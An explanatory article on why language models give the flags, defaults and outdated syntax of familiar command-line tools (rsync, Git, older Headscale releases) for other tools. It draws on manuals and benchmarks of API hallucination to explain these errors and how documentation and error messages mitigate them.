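# Why language models attribute the flags and behaviour of familiar tools to other software

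## Command-line tools, flags and the errors of transfer

A command-line tool is a program that people run by typing its name and some instructions into a terminal. Most of those instructions are flags (also called options), such as `--dry-run`, which change what a command does. Some tools also take a subcommand, an action word after the program's name, such as `diff` in `git diff`. Few people remember the flags of more than a handful of tools, so many now ask a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write the command.

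Language models usually answer questions about well-known command-line tools correctly. When asked about a little-known tool, they often give the flags, defaults or syntax of a more famous program, with no sign of doubt. The target tool is the program the user asked about, and the source tool is the better-known program whose behaviour the model carries over. Transfer means applying what is true of the source tool to the target tool, rightly or wrongly. Incorrect transfer is a form of hallucination, which is output that presents something false or nonexistent as fact.

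### A backup command in rsync and in rclone

rsync copies files between folders and between machines. rclone does much the same job for cloud storage such as Google Drive, and its developers invite the comparison: in the README of rclone (2025) they call it "rsync for cloud storage". rclone is hardly obscure, and a current model may well get everything below right. The pair is useful anyway, because the two manuals settle every point and because the tools overlap so much that the differences are easy to miss.

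Suppose someone has a backup folder containing `photos`, `music` and `documents`, and wants to refresh the photos. They could run `rsync -a photos /backup`. According to the rsync manual, a source directory without a trailing slash means "copy the directory by name", so the pictures go into `/backup/photos`. With a trailing slash (`photos/`), rsync copies only the directory's contents, so the pictures go directly into `/backup`.

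In rclone, a trailing slash on the source path makes no difference. The `rclone copy` page tells rsync users that rclone "always works as if you had written a trailing /". So `rclone copy photos remote:backup` copies the pictures directly into the backup folder instead of a `photos` subfolder, which is untidy but harmless.

`rclone sync photos remote:backup` is another matter. rsync leaves extra files at the destination alone unless the user adds `--delete`. By contrast, the rclone manual defines `sync` as making the destination identical to the source, deletions included, and points anyone who wants to keep the extra files to `copy`. Now put the two habits together. The user expects the pictures to go into a `photos` folder, and expects nothing to disappear, since the command has no `--delete` in it. What rclone does is make the whole backup folder match the contents of `photos`. The music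 and the documents are gone. (The command the user wanted was `rclone sync photos remote:backup/photos`.)

A trial run would have caught this, and the rsync flag for it also works in rclone, where `-n` is likewise short for `--dry-run`. Both projects urge users to try it before any command that deletes. Both tools also skip deletions after errors (rsync after read errors on the sending side, rclone after any error) and keep excluded files at the destination unless the user adds `--delete-excluded`.

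Exclusion patterns are harder because much of the notation is the same. In both rsync and rclone, `*` stops at a slash and `**` does not, and `--exclude '*.bak'` skips files ending in `.bak`. But when rsync excludes a directory, it skips everything inside, so `--exclude=cache` is enough to leave out a whole cache folder. As rclone's *Filtering, includes and excludes* explains, rclone applies its filters to file paths, not directories. Its `--exclude cache` therefore skips only files named exactly `cache`, and rclone still copies the folder of that name in full. To exclude the folder, the user has to write `cache/**` or `cache/`.

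Order matters too. Take `--exclude private.jpg --include '*.jpg'`. rsync applies rules in the order the user typed them, the first match wins, and anything unmatched goes through, so it copies everything except `private.jpg`. rclone processes all `--include` flags before any `--exclude` flags, whatever their order on the line, and an `--include` implies that everything else stays out. The same words therefore upload every JPEG, `private.jpg` among them, and nothing else. (The rclone developers advise against mixing the two flags at all.)

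| rsync habit | What rsync does | What rclone does | Does the habit carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add `-n` to test a command | Trial run, no changes | Trial run, no changes | Yes |
| Omit the slash after a source directory | Copies the directory by name | Copies only its contents | No |
| Omit `--delete` to keep extra files | Keeps them | `sync` deletes them, `copy` keeps them | Only with `copy` |
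| `--exclude '*.bak'` | Skips `.bak` files | Skips `.bak` files | Yes |
| `--exclude=cache` for a folder | Skips the folder and its contents | Skips only files with that exact name | No |
| Start a pattern with `/` | Anchors it at the top of the transfer, which includes the directory's own name if the source has no trailing slash | Anchors it at the root of the source path | Only if the rsync source ended in a slash |
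| Put an exclude before an include | Applies the exclude first | Applies the include first | No |

The filtering page in the rclone documentation (2020) had a section headed "Differences between rsync and rclone patterns". A contributor who later rewrote the page removed the section, explaining in the commit message that it was hard enough to describe how the filters work "without also setting out how they do not". That was a sensible choice for human readers of the manual, but the section had directly compared the two tools, which made it the most useful text for any person or model used to rsync.

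### Exit codes in diff and git diff

When a program finishes, it returns a number called the exit status, which scripts use to decide what to do next. Plain `diff` compares files, and according to GNU's *Invoking diff*, it returns 0 for no differences, 1 for some differences and 2 for trouble. `git diff` shows changes in a project under the version-control system Git. Its output looks much like that of `diff`, but by default it returns 0 whether or not anything has changed.

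Git follows the rule only if the user sets `--exit-code`, an option Riesen (2007) added in *Allow git-diff exit with codes similar to diff(1)*. Without that option, the patched program does not return its "has changes" value. A build script meant to stop when `git diff` finds uncommitted changes will therefore never stop unless its author adds `--exit-code`, or `--quiet`, which implies `--exit-code` and hides the output.

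Testing can reinforce the mistake. The Git manual describes a `--no-index` mode, which compares two paths on disk and implies `--exit-code`. Git uses this mode automatically when someone runs `git diff a b` outside a project. A person who tries the command on two different files in a scratch folder therefore gets an exit status of 1 and reasonably concludes that `git diff` works like `diff`. Inside a project, with both files under Git's control, the same command returns 0 whatever the files contain.

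### Four kinds of error

These examples, plus one made-up flag, are enough to separate four errors.

1. An invented flag exists in neither tool. `--keep-extras` would be a natural name for "do not delete anything", but neither rsync nor rclone has it.
2. A borrowed flag exists only in the source tool. `rsync -az --delete` is a very common opening, and rclone's options for `sync` include no `-a`, no `-z` and no plain `--delete`.
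3. A false friend (the language teacher's term for a word that looks the same in two languages and means different things) is a flag that exists in both tools with different meanings. In rsync, `-i` prints a line for each change. In rclone, as rclone's *Usage* describes it, `-i` makes the program wait for confirmation before each destructive step.
4. A wrongly assumed default involves no flag at all. The user, or the model, is mistaken about what happens when the command line is silent on a point: whether extra files survive, or what exit status comes back.

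Invented and borrowed flags usually do the least damage. A tool's parser, the part that reads the command line, normally stops with an error at any flag that isn't on its list of valid names. This happens before the program has touched a file, so the user loses only a minute.

Sometimes a flag exists but doesn't have the effect attributed to it. In the rclone forum's *Options and when they have effect not properly documented or handled*, a user moving data between storage clusters reported that removing several performance flags didn't change the copying speed. rclone had accepted them all without any warning or error. (The same user mentioned that AI assistants had disagreed about whether rclone handles versioned files.) When a model recommends such a flag for speed, the command runs without an error, so the advice looks fine.

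False friends, flags that two tools share but that behave differently in each, usually cause no error, because the parser recognises the name and cannot check what the user meant by it. With `-l`, rsync copies a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) as a link, while rclone writes a small text file ending in `.rclonelink`. Someone who restores that backup by other means will find text where the links used to be. With `-c`, both tools compare files by checksum, a short fingerprint of their contents, but where no checksum is available rclone compares only sizes and can miss an edit that left the size unchanged. A few false friends do cause an error by chance. In rsync, `-t` preserves modification times, but in `rclone sync` it expects a time format, so it takes the next word on the line as its value and the command probably fails because an argument is missing.

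If a model is wrong about a tool's default behaviour, the command it writes can still be valid, and the parser will accept it. Every word in `rclone sync photos remote:backup` is valid, and the command has no flags for a careful user to check in the manual. This is also the kind of error that destroyed the music and the documents. Checking that a model's flags exist is worth doing, but it catches only the less harmful mistakes.

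### Where the answer comes from

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of text and code, the training corpus. At each point in that text the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. After training, the same computation runs forwards: the model produces probabilities, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is then the product of the steps,

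P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × P(t₃ | question, t₁, t₂) × …

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens in order. Later training shapes the tone of the answers and pushes them towards being correct and helpful, but it leaves this loop in place. No step in the loop looks up a manual, unless someone has put the manual into the prompt or given the model a way to fetch it.

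A model may have to complete a command that so far consists of a program name, the word `sync`, a source, a destination and two hyphens. The training corpus contains many lines of roughly this shape, and in a large share of them the program is rsync and the next word is `delete`. Only the program's name makes `delete` less likely here. The name shifts the probabilities a lot if the corpus contains plenty of text about the tool, but only a little if the tool is rare, in which case `delete` remains the most likely continuation.

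A fluent description of a flag is poor evidence that the description is correct, because a model learns the wording and the fact from different texts. Take the sentence "The `--delete` flag removes files from the destination that no longer exist in the source." Nearly all of it is standard manual prose, which a model has learned from thousands of manuals and can produce just as smoothly with any program's name in front. Only the pairing of this flag with this program, which takes a few tokens, depends on text about the program itself. A fluent answer is therefore good evidence that the training corpus contained manuals, but little evidence that it contained this program's manual.

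### Why transfer is often right

Transfer is still a reasonable policy, because developers copy each other's conventions on purpose so that users don't have to learn each new program from scratch. `--help` and `--verbose` mean the same thing nearly everywhere. In `diff`, `git diff` and `rclone`, a bare `--` marks the end of the flags, so that a file name that begins with a hyphen can follow. A lone `-` in place of a file name stands for standard input in `diff` and in several rsync and rclone options.

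Rclone copies much more from rsync. Of the thirteen flags that rclone groups under "Sync Options", seven have the same name in rsync, and both manuals describe `--backup-dir` almost identically, as "make backups into hierarchy based in DIR". Someone who guessed from rsync without reading the rclone manual would get `--size-only`, `--max-delete` and `--update` right. A model that did not guess this way would be much less useful on new or obscure tools, where a good analogy may be the only information it has.

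People draw the same analogies between tools and make the same mistakes. A writer on the Fedora mailing list (2020) who had used rsync for years believed that if `B` did not yet exist, `rsync -ia A B` would create it as a copy of `A`, as the ordinary copy command `cp -a A B` does. rsync instead creates `B` and puts `A` inside it. The writer found this out by running the command and looking at the result, which a model answering from its training alone cannot do.

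The risk is highest where a tool's makers have borrowed most of another tool's conventions and changed a few. Jujutsu, a newer version-control program that can work on Git repositories, has this relationship to Git. The many matching flags and terms make the analogy look sound, and the model states its wrong guesses about the others as confidently as its correct ones.

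## Jujutsu and Headscale: commands carried over from Git and from an older release

Anyone who knows Git can guess much of Jujutsu, whose command is `jj`. `jj show` and `jj restore` work much like the Git commands of the same name, and `jj diff` accepts `--stat`, `--name-only` and `-w`. Committing works differently. In Git, the user adds edits to a staging area with `git add`, and `git commit` records only those edits. Jujutsu has no staging area and automatically commits the working copy, which is the project's files as they currently are on disk.

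### Git commands typed into jj

The documentation in Jujutsu's *jj-cli 0.41.0* includes a table of Git commands and their jj equivalents. The table, the manual pages and the source code together show what happens when someone types `jj` in place of `git`.

| Git habit | Typed into jj | Result | What the user needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git restore notes.txt` | `jj restore notes.txt` | Works | The same |
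| `git clone <url>` | `jj clone <url>` | Error that names the right command | `jj git clone <url>` |
| `git diff --cached` | `jj diff --cached` | Error, no such flag | `jj diff` |
| `git diff main` | `jj diff main` | Runs, but reads `main` as a path | `jj diff --from main` |
| `git diff --quiet` as a test for changes | `jj diff --quiet` | Runs, prints the diff, always signals success | A check for empty output |
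| `git commit -m "Fix typo"` after staging one file | `jj commit -m "Fix typo"` | Runs, commits every edited file | The same, with the file name at the end |

Passing `--cached` to `jj diff` is a harmless mistake. In Git, that flag (or its synonym `--staged`) shows what the next commit will contain. Jujutsu's manual page, *jj-diff(1)*, lists neither flag, so the parser rejects the command. Since jj has no staging area, plain `jj diff` already shows those changes.

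`git diff main` compares the user's files with the branch `main`. In Jujutsu (`jj`), a bare word after `diff` is a path, so `jj diff main` asks for current changes to a file or folder called `main`. If that path doesn't exist, jj prints no diff, only a notice that nothing matched. According to Jujutsu's source code, the command then exits with status 0, which a script or a person in a hurry could take to mean "no differences from `main`". The mistake is harder to notice in a project with both a branch and a folder called `docs`, because `jj diff docs` prints the current changes to the folder and no notice appears.

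Someone who half remembers that jj wants a flag before a revision might try `jj diff -r main`. That command also runs, but it shows what the latest commit on `main` changed relative to its parent. The range syntax differs too. `jj diff -r A..B` corresponds to `git diff A...B`, with three dots.

The most misleading flag here is probably `--quiet`. Scripts can use `git diff --quiet` as a silent test for changes. In jj, all subcommands share a `--quiet` option, which Jujutsu's *jj-git(1)* describes as silencing "non-primary command output". The diff is the primary output of `jj diff`, so it still appears. Because `jj diff` has no counterpart to Git's `--exit-code`, it also returns 0 with or without changes, so a script that relies on it to deploy only from a clean repository would deploy every time.

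Most of these mistakes are easy to repair. jj keeps a log of its operations, and `jj undo` reverses the last one, so a commit that included too many files takes a minute or two to fix if somebody notices.

### Coding agents in jj repositories

A coding agent is a language model in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the output goes back into the prompt for the next step. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about these agents, calls them "really good" at Git's advanced features for rewriting history. Developers who prefer jj report more trouble. *How to Use Jujutsu (jj) with Claude Code* (2025) opens with its author's difficulty in getting Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to use jj at all, because it "defaults to git".

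An agent can fall back on Git in a jj repository without seeing an error. Many jj repositories are "colocated", meaning that they contain Git's data folder next to jj's own, so Git commands work in them. Running a Git command there can do more harm than giving jj a Git flag. As joshka explains in *JJ Workflow*, most jj commands take a snapshot of the files when they run. If an agent uses `git reset --hard` to discard edits made since the last snapshot, `jj undo` can't bring them back.

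Developers write Jujutsu instructions for coding agents to load into their prompts. Many read like lists of Git habits to unlearn. In *Jujutsu Agent Instructions*, joshka forbids Git for local work in any repository with a `.jj` folder and tells the agent to recover from mistakes with `jj undo` and related commands "instead of Git reset or stash habits". One skill (a reusable instruction file) on skills.sh includes a translation table that lists `git diff --staged` as "N/A". Another skill there lists common mistakes, including pushing before moving the bookmark, jj's version of a branch name. In *using-jujutsu*, Amolith warns that `jj commit` without file names also commits scratch files and experiments.

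Amolith and joshka also have agents add `--git` to `jj diff` so that the output is in Git's format. joshka does this because the format is "more in-distribution for coding agents", meaning closer to the models' training data. This is sensible because the model doesn't have to adapt to an unfamiliar format.

These accounts are anecdotal and give no error rate, since nobody counted how many jj commands an agent got right. People write such files after something has gone wrong, so the files are bound to overrepresent trouble. Some of the advice has little to do with Git. Amolith's first rule is never to use `--interactive`, because it opens an editor that the agent can't operate, but `git add -p` would be just as much of a problem. The agent's prompt, as well as the model's training, may also lead it to use Git. Smith (2026), in *jj-ified fork of superpowers*, describes maintaining patches that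 rewrite a popular plugin for coding agents, since "most agent tooling" assumes Git. An agent whose prompt describes a Git workflow would use Git even if its training had favoured neither program.

### Headscale and its removed subcommand

With Headscale, the commands are carried over from an older release of the same program. Headscale is an open-source server that coordinates a private network of machines running Tailscale, for people who prefer not to depend on Tailscale's own server. A machine in the network (a node) can offer to pass traffic on to other addresses, and the administrator decides which of these routes to allow. For a long time, the administrator listed the numbered routes with `headscale routes list` and then allowed one with a command such as `headscale routes enable -r 3`.

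Headscale removed the `routes` subcommand in version 0.26.0, which its *CHANGELOG* (2025) dates to 14 May 2025. The new commands are `headscale nodes list-routes` and `headscale nodes approve-routes`. The second takes a node's number and a list of address blocks such as `10.0.0.0/8`.

In April 2026, nearly a year later, the developer eordano's *LLMs, Interpolation, and the Ossification of CLIs* described how Claude Code handled this change. Every time, the agent began with `headscale routes enable`, got an error, and tried one variation on the old syntax after another. Eventually it went to an issue on the project's GitHub page and worked out what had happened.

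Trying variations was reasonable. The deleted code had accepted `route` and `r` as short forms of `routes`, so the next guess might well have been right. But every variation came from the same outdated text.

Suppose the agent, or its user, finds the new command but still assumes the old behaviour. `routes enable` switched on one route and left the others alone. The old instructions for setting up an exit node (a machine that carries the others' internet traffic) accordingly ran it twice, once for route 3 and once for route 4. Now do the same for two office networks:

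- `headscale nodes approve-routes --identifier 1 --routes 10.0.0.0/8`
- `headscale nodes approve-routes --identifier 1 --routes 192.168.0.0/24`

The second command cancels the first because `approve-routes` replaces the node's whole list of approved routes with the routes the user passes. `10.0.0.0/8` is no longer approved, so the other machines lose their route to that network. Headscale prints "Node updated" both times. The correct form puts both blocks in one command, separated by a comma, as Headscale's current documentation does.

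The code change in Headscale could cause two more mistakes. The `-r` flag used to take the number of a route and now takes a list of address blocks. The new flag is also optional and defaults to an empty list, so as that code stood, a user who left it out would have sent the server an empty list of approved routes.

Headscale's release notes list the removal under "BREAKING" and give examples of both new commands. But the node in the example starts with no approved routes, so the example doesn't show that a later call overwrites an earlier one, and the notes don't warn about it. An agent that read them carefully would get the syntax right but could still cut off a network.

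### Measured results on outdated functions

The best measurements of how often models write for the wrong version cover libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions that programmers call from their own code. A renamed function parameter is similar to a renamed flag, but the percentages below are not error rates for shell commands.

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 Python problems about changes that broke existing code in 26 libraries. Each prompt named the exact version, and hidden tests ran the model's code against that version. One problem asked for a violin plot with version 0.13.0 of the plotting library Seaborn. GPT-4o mini set the smoothing width with `bw=1.5`, which that version had deprecated in favour of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

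The test uses versions released between 2014 and 2023, chosen so that most of the models had probably been trained on them. The difficulty was keeping several versions apart. The largest commercial models of the time, including o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved about half of the problems. Some of the failures must be ordinary programming mistakes, which the test can't separate from version confusion. Claude Code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with access to the internet and a terminal, scored 48.8%, the same as the model without tools. Evidently, such access doesn't help much when nothing prompts the agent to look things up.

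Models did best on "semantic" changes, in which a function keeps its name but behaves differently, and worst on newly added features. This seems to conflict with the previous section, where silent differences in behaviour were the dangerous ones. But semantic changes were the rarest type in the set, so the result may not mean much.

A year later, in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the prompt states the change. They collected 270 updates to Python libraries from after the models' training data ended and gave 11 models a short description of each. For example, one description said that SciPy had removed `scipy.histogram` and that users should call `numpy.histogram` instead. About a quarter of the answers ignored the description. Of the rest, 42.55% ran. Adding the full documentation raised that figure to 66.36%.

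Results varied widely around these averages. Given only a note naming the replacement for a deprecated function, GPT-4o mini used the replacement in 89% of cases and CodeLlama-13B in 16%. Changes to an existing function's parameters or return value were hardest for the models, even with the documentation in the prompt. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar call conflicts more strongly with what the model has learned than a new name does.

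These models' training data ended in 2023, and current models would surely do better. The study is also weaker evidence than its title suggests that old habits alone explain the failures. In its best setup, with documentation and a self-check, 195 answers still failed to adopt the change. Only 16% of those used the old function alone, while 42% left out what the update required.

Language models keep producing outdated commands partly because developers leave old code in place. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that developers eventually replace only 22% of their uses of deprecated functions. The rest stay in public code and end up in the training data for later models.

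### What an error message can repair

Headscale responded to the old command with `unknown command "routes" for "headscale"`. eordano wanted the error to list `nodes list-routes` and `nodes approve-routes` as the replacements for `routes`. After a failure, the model computes its next command from the same learned probabilities as before, plus whatever text the failure added to the prompt. "Unknown command" adds only that `routes` is wrong here, so the model has to draw an alternative from its training, where nearly all the alternatives are old too. Listing the replacements would put the correct commands in the prompt.

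Jujutsu already suggests the right command for two common mistakes. Typing `jj clone` produces an error that ends "Perhaps you meant `jj git clone`?", and `jj init` produces a similar one. The developer who added the `jj clone` hint meant it for new users, but agents can use it too.

Error feedback generally helps models. In *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra and colleagues showed models the error from a visible test and let them try again, which raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the hidden tests from 48.8% to 65.9%. But Python's errors are often more informative than "unknown command". In the Seaborn example, the failed test's message named both correct parameters.

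The evidence on wording only partly supports eordano's argument. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) varied the text of error messages for five models. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting agents to tools.) When the agent's own call was at fault, such as when it omitted a field or used the wrong tool, the wording made little difference, and recovery stayed within four percentage points of the rate with a generic notice. But when the agent lacked a permission, recovery was 53% if the message named the login tool and 28% if it read "Please re-authorize to continue."

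I think this result is compatible with eordano's claim, even though a wrong subcommand is a fault in the agent's own call, because an agent using MCP normally has a description of every tool and its parameters in the prompt and can use it to correct a bad call.

Claude Code had nothing comparable for Headscale until it looked. In that situation, a named replacement serves the same purpose as the tool description under MCP.

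A hint also has to be correct. One message in the same study included a terminal command that did not fix the problem, and removing that command raised recovery by 37.5 points on average. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) similarly reports from practice that hints recommending tools the agent doesn't have send it into loops of errors. A message that names a replacement therefore needs updating when the replacement changes.

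eordano's proposed wording has a gap of its own. It would take the agent straight to `approve-routes` without mentioning that the command replaces the whole list. The failed attempts with `routes` were annoying but changed nothing on the server, whereas the first successful `approve-routes` might disconnect an office. Four more words in the message, "replaces all approved routes", would deal with that.

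### Another program's syntax and a tool's own past

The name `jj` makes a model less likely to use Git's syntax, but the name `headscale` makes an outdated command more likely. Text about Headscale's routes from before May 2025 pairs `headscale` with `routes`, which was correct at the time. More text about Headscale helps only if it is recent, and the old pages remain available. An undated guide hosted by Mintlify, a documentation platform, still recommends `headscale routes list`.

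An agent also needs different information to avoid each mistake. In a jj repository, it needs to know which program it is dealing with, and the `.jj` folder shows this. With Headscale, it knows the program but needs the version, which the command it is about to write doesn't show. *GitChameleon 2.0* gave the version in every prompt, and models still made mistakes, so the agent also needs the manual or the program's help output to learn what changed.

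The Headscale episode leads eordano to conclude that if every change to a command breaks the work of thousands of people who rely on models, developers have a reason never to change anything. This incentive is plausible, and it extends an old one, because human users have always complained when a familiar command disappeared. But eordano gives no example of a developer who held back a change for this reason.

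According to Headscale's *CHANGELOG* (2026), version 0.28 changed how users expire and delete the keys that let new machines join, and removed the command for moving a node between users. In version 0.29, the developers followed the gentler approach that eordano recommends: they deprecated `headscale nodes register` in favour of `headscale auth register`, but the old command will keep working until a later release. This spares agents and their users a sudden failure, but it also lets agents keep writing the old command successfully, and the scripts they leave behind will add to the supply of outdated examples.

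## Rare cloud functions: how scarce training data leads to invented calls

Claude Code kept trying Headscale's old commands because so much of the text about them was out of date. With many other tools, the problem is that hardly anyone has written about them.

rsync's `--delete` appears in the manual, in forum answers to people who have just lost files, in tutorials, and in deployment scripts that use it without comment. Each of these puts the flag in a different context, next to the same program name. A niche tool's flag may appear only in the project's README, its source code and one bug report. If the author has renamed the flag since, those three may not even agree.

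People who assemble training corpora can widen this gap unintentionally. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes how one large open corpus of code, The Stack v2, was built. To collect documentation, its builders looked up the home pages of the most popular libraries, crawled a hand-picked list of documentation sites, and took programming blogs and tutorials from existing copies of the web. A niche tool could still get in through its own source code and README. The builders also limited the share of big projects by keeping only 100 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) from any project with more than 1,000, but sampling rules can't add forum answers about niche tools if nobody wrote them.

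Ordinary code is just as uneven, with a few Java methods such as `List.add` appearing everywhere and most appearing in only a handful of projects. Matsuda, Machida and Lo explain in *Tail-aware N-version Machine Learning Models for Reliable API Recommendation* (2026) that training favours the common methods because it aims to reduce the average error over the whole corpus. A mistake about a function that occurs five times barely affects that average.

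### CloudAPIBench

Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*. Their benchmark, CloudAPIBench, has 622 short Python tasks, each of which needs one function from Amazon's AWS or Microsoft's Azure. Each task loads the right library, sets up a connection, gives a comment such as "Add a user to an IAM group", and stops just before the function's name, so the model has to write the call.

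Jain and colleagues measured how rare each function was by counting how often its name occurred, as a call or a definition, in the Amazon- and Azure-related files of The Stack v2. They classed names with 0 to 10 occurrences as low frequency, 11 to 100 as medium and 101 or more as high.

They scored each call against a stub, which is an empty function with the same name and parameters as the real one. A call is valid if Python can match its arguments to the stub's parameters. For example, `add_user_to_group` needs a `GroupName` and a `UserName`, so a call fails if it omits either one or writes `Group` instead of `GroupName`. The stub doesn't check whether the values make sense. A command-line parser checks flags in much the same way, so these results probably extend to shell commands better than those of most programming tests do, although the study didn't test any shell commands.

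| Model | High frequency: valid calls | Medium frequency | Low frequency | HumanEval (general programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 84.39% | 37.33% | 11.61% | 31.44% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.78% | 57.33% | 24.72% | 44.15% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.24% | 70.00% | 34.83% | 52.45% |
| GPT-4o | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% | 90.20% |

All twelve models tested showed this decline from common functions to rare ones. In the last two rows, GPT-4o is only about four points ahead of DeepSeekCoder-33B on rare functions, although it was far better at general programming. Even a programmer who can work out an algorithm from first principles can't work out what Microsoft decided to call a function.

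These numbers are out of date. The version of GPT-4o tested is from May 2024, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with 2026 models. Current models would surely score higher, partly because some functions that were rare in 2024 are no longer rare.

### What the models wrote instead

When GPT-4o got a call to a rare function wrong, it invented a function that doesn't exist 53% of the time, used the right function with the wrong arguments 34% of the time, and used a real function that does something else 13% of the time. In the other four model families, the largest model also invented the function in more than half of its failures.

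Jain and colleagues show three failures by CodeGemma-7B, a small Google model. When asked for the health of a deployed application, it wrote `get_application_health`, a real function with a similar name to the correct one, `get_deployed_application_health`.

For the comment "Get latest upgrade details for compose deployment", the model wrote `get_latest_upgrade_details`. No such function exists, and the real one is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. The invented name is the comment's first four words joined by underscores. The model also passed `resource_group_name`, apparently because many Azure functions take that argument, although the real function doesn't.

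The third failure involved a common function, Amazon's `complete_lifecycle_action`. The model passed it `LifecycleHookToken`, but the parameter is `LifecycleActionToken`. (`LifecycleHookName`, in the same call, is correct.)

These examples suggest that invented names often resemble real ones, but Jain and colleagues didn't count how often. *A Comprehensive Framework for Evaluating API-oriented Code Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar case in Java, where a model recommended the nonexistent `createCompatibleGraphics()`. Java does have `createCompatibleImage()`. A model writes a name piece by piece, so it can start on a real name and finish with a plausible but wrong word.

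Another of the Java errors may have been borrowed from a different class. MagiCoder, an open model for code, gave the `Hashtable` class a method `boolean remove(Object o)`. `Hashtable` has two `remove` methods, neither with that signature, and the study's explanation is that the model blended them. But `ArrayList`, a class that Java programmers use constantly, has a method with exactly that signature, so borrowing explains the error at least as well as blending does.

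### The documentation experiment

Jain and colleagues then tried giving the models documentation. The model writes a guess, software uses the guess to search the documentation, and the results go at the top of the prompt for a second attempt. They first guaranteed that the search found the right page and varied how much of it they gave StarCoder2-3B.

| Added to the prompt | Average length in tokens | Valid calls, all frequencies |
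|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 41.80% |
| Function name | 36 | 52.73% |
| Description | 79 | 53.22% |
| Specification | 53 | 86.82% |
| Description and specification | 95 | 87.14% |
| Full page (up to 5,000 characters) | 685 | 88.75% |

The specification was only the function's name and a list of its required and optional arguments, with no explanation of any of them. Telling the model the name still left nearly half the calls invalid, so much of what it lacked was the arguments. For a command-line tool, the equivalent would be a bare list of flags. (What full manuals do for shell commands is a later subject.)

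A bare list looks so good here partly because the stub checks only names. The list would not have shown that Headscale's `approve-routes` overwrites earlier approvals.

A real search sometimes finds the wrong documentation page. Jain and colleagues simulated this by supplying one page each time and making it the right one in half the cases. StarCoder2-3B's rate of valid calls still rose from 11.61% to 46.07% on rare functions, but it fell from 84.39% to 67.32% on common ones, because the wrong pages led the model away from calls it could already write correctly. The search had to be right more than 80% of the time for the model to do as well on common functions as it had without documentation.

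The documentation lowered GPT-4o's scores the most. Its validity on common functions fell from 93.66% to 54.63%, and its average over all tasks fell from 66.40% to 51.45%. The prompt told it to use the supplied page as a reference, and because it was trained to follow instructions, it may have done so even when the page was about something else.

*To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which LLaMA-8B, a small open model, was asked to check whether a dictionary's keys were all lower case or all upper case. The search had supplied a page about copying data to a graphics card, so the model wrote a program to run the check there. The program failed every test. Without the page, the model wrote ordinary Python that failed only some of them.

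### Two rules for when to retrieve

One remedy is to fetch documentation only when the model seems to need it. Jain and colleagues tested two rules for deciding this.

Under the look-up rule, software checks whether the function in the model's first attempt is on a list of real functions, and fetches documentation only if it isn't. With the same unreliable search, this brought StarCoder2-3B back to 85.37% on common functions. On rare ones it reached 35.96%, about ten points less than when the software always fetched a page. The difference comes from calls that pass the check but are still wrong, because the function is real but unsuitable or the arguments are wrong. Similar mistakes occur outside this benchmark. In *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025) classified about 6,700 faulty method names and arguments by hand, and single out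 inventions and real-but-unsuitable choices as persistent problems.

A look-up rule for flags would have the same limitation. In an rclone command, it would catch a borrowed flag such as `--delete`, which rclone doesn't have, but miss one such as `-i`, which rclone has but with a different meaning.

The confidence rule scores each call by the lowest probability the model assigned to any piece of the function's name as it wrote. If the score is below a threshold, the software fetches documentation. For example, a name whose pieces had probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.41 would score 0.41. The rule uses the lowest probability because one wrong piece makes the whole name wrong, and an average could be high even when one piece had a low probability. Calls with higher scores were more often valid, and a threshold of 0.7 to 0.8 worked best for StarCoder2-3B.

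Combining the rules, so that either one could trigger a search, worked better than always searching. With GPT-4o, the software fetched documentation for 3.41% of the common functions and 50.56% of the rare ones. Valid calls rose to 94.15% on common functions, 82.00% on medium ones and 55.43% on rare ones. The search found the right page only half the time, and nearly half the calls to rare functions were still invalid.

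The confidence rule depends on the model being less sure of wrong names than of right ones. If a popular tool's flag displaces the correct one, the model may assign the wrong name a high probability, and the rule would do nothing.

### What documentation should contain

The success of the bare specification seems to conflict with a result in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025). Chen, Chen and colleagues tested four less common Python libraries and found that code examples were the most useful part of the documentation. Deleting the parameter list even helped slightly.

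However, each page in that experiment contained the example from which the researchers had made the task, so the answer was in the prompt. When they used pages with a different example of the same function, all four main models did better with the example removed. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite went from 69.17% to 79.70%. The models had been copying the example's usage when the task needed something else. An example of a flag in a manual could mislead a model in the same way if the user wants something other than what the example shows.

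### Functions outside the public corpus

A company's internal software is an extreme case, since public text may not mention its functions at all. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, tested four small open models on 200 snippets from an internal project at Huawei. Half the snippets called functions from outside libraries and half called the project's own. The models hallucinated 12.75% of the library calls and 85.25% of the project-specific ones. The gap is large, but the test covered only one project and four small models.

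Rarity isn't the only cause of this gap. The snippet alone didn't show the models what the project's functions were, and an experienced programmer from another company would also have had to guess. More surprisingly, the models still hallucinated about 44% of the project-specific calls when the researchers put valid functions in the prompt.

An open-source Java example in the same paper shows that a model can fall back on naming conventions. The correct call was `willReact()`, which reports whether a character in a simulation will react, but CodeLlama-7B wrote `getReact()`. The class has a `setReact` method, which Java convention pairs with `getReact`, so a Java programmer who couldn't see the class might well have guessed the same.

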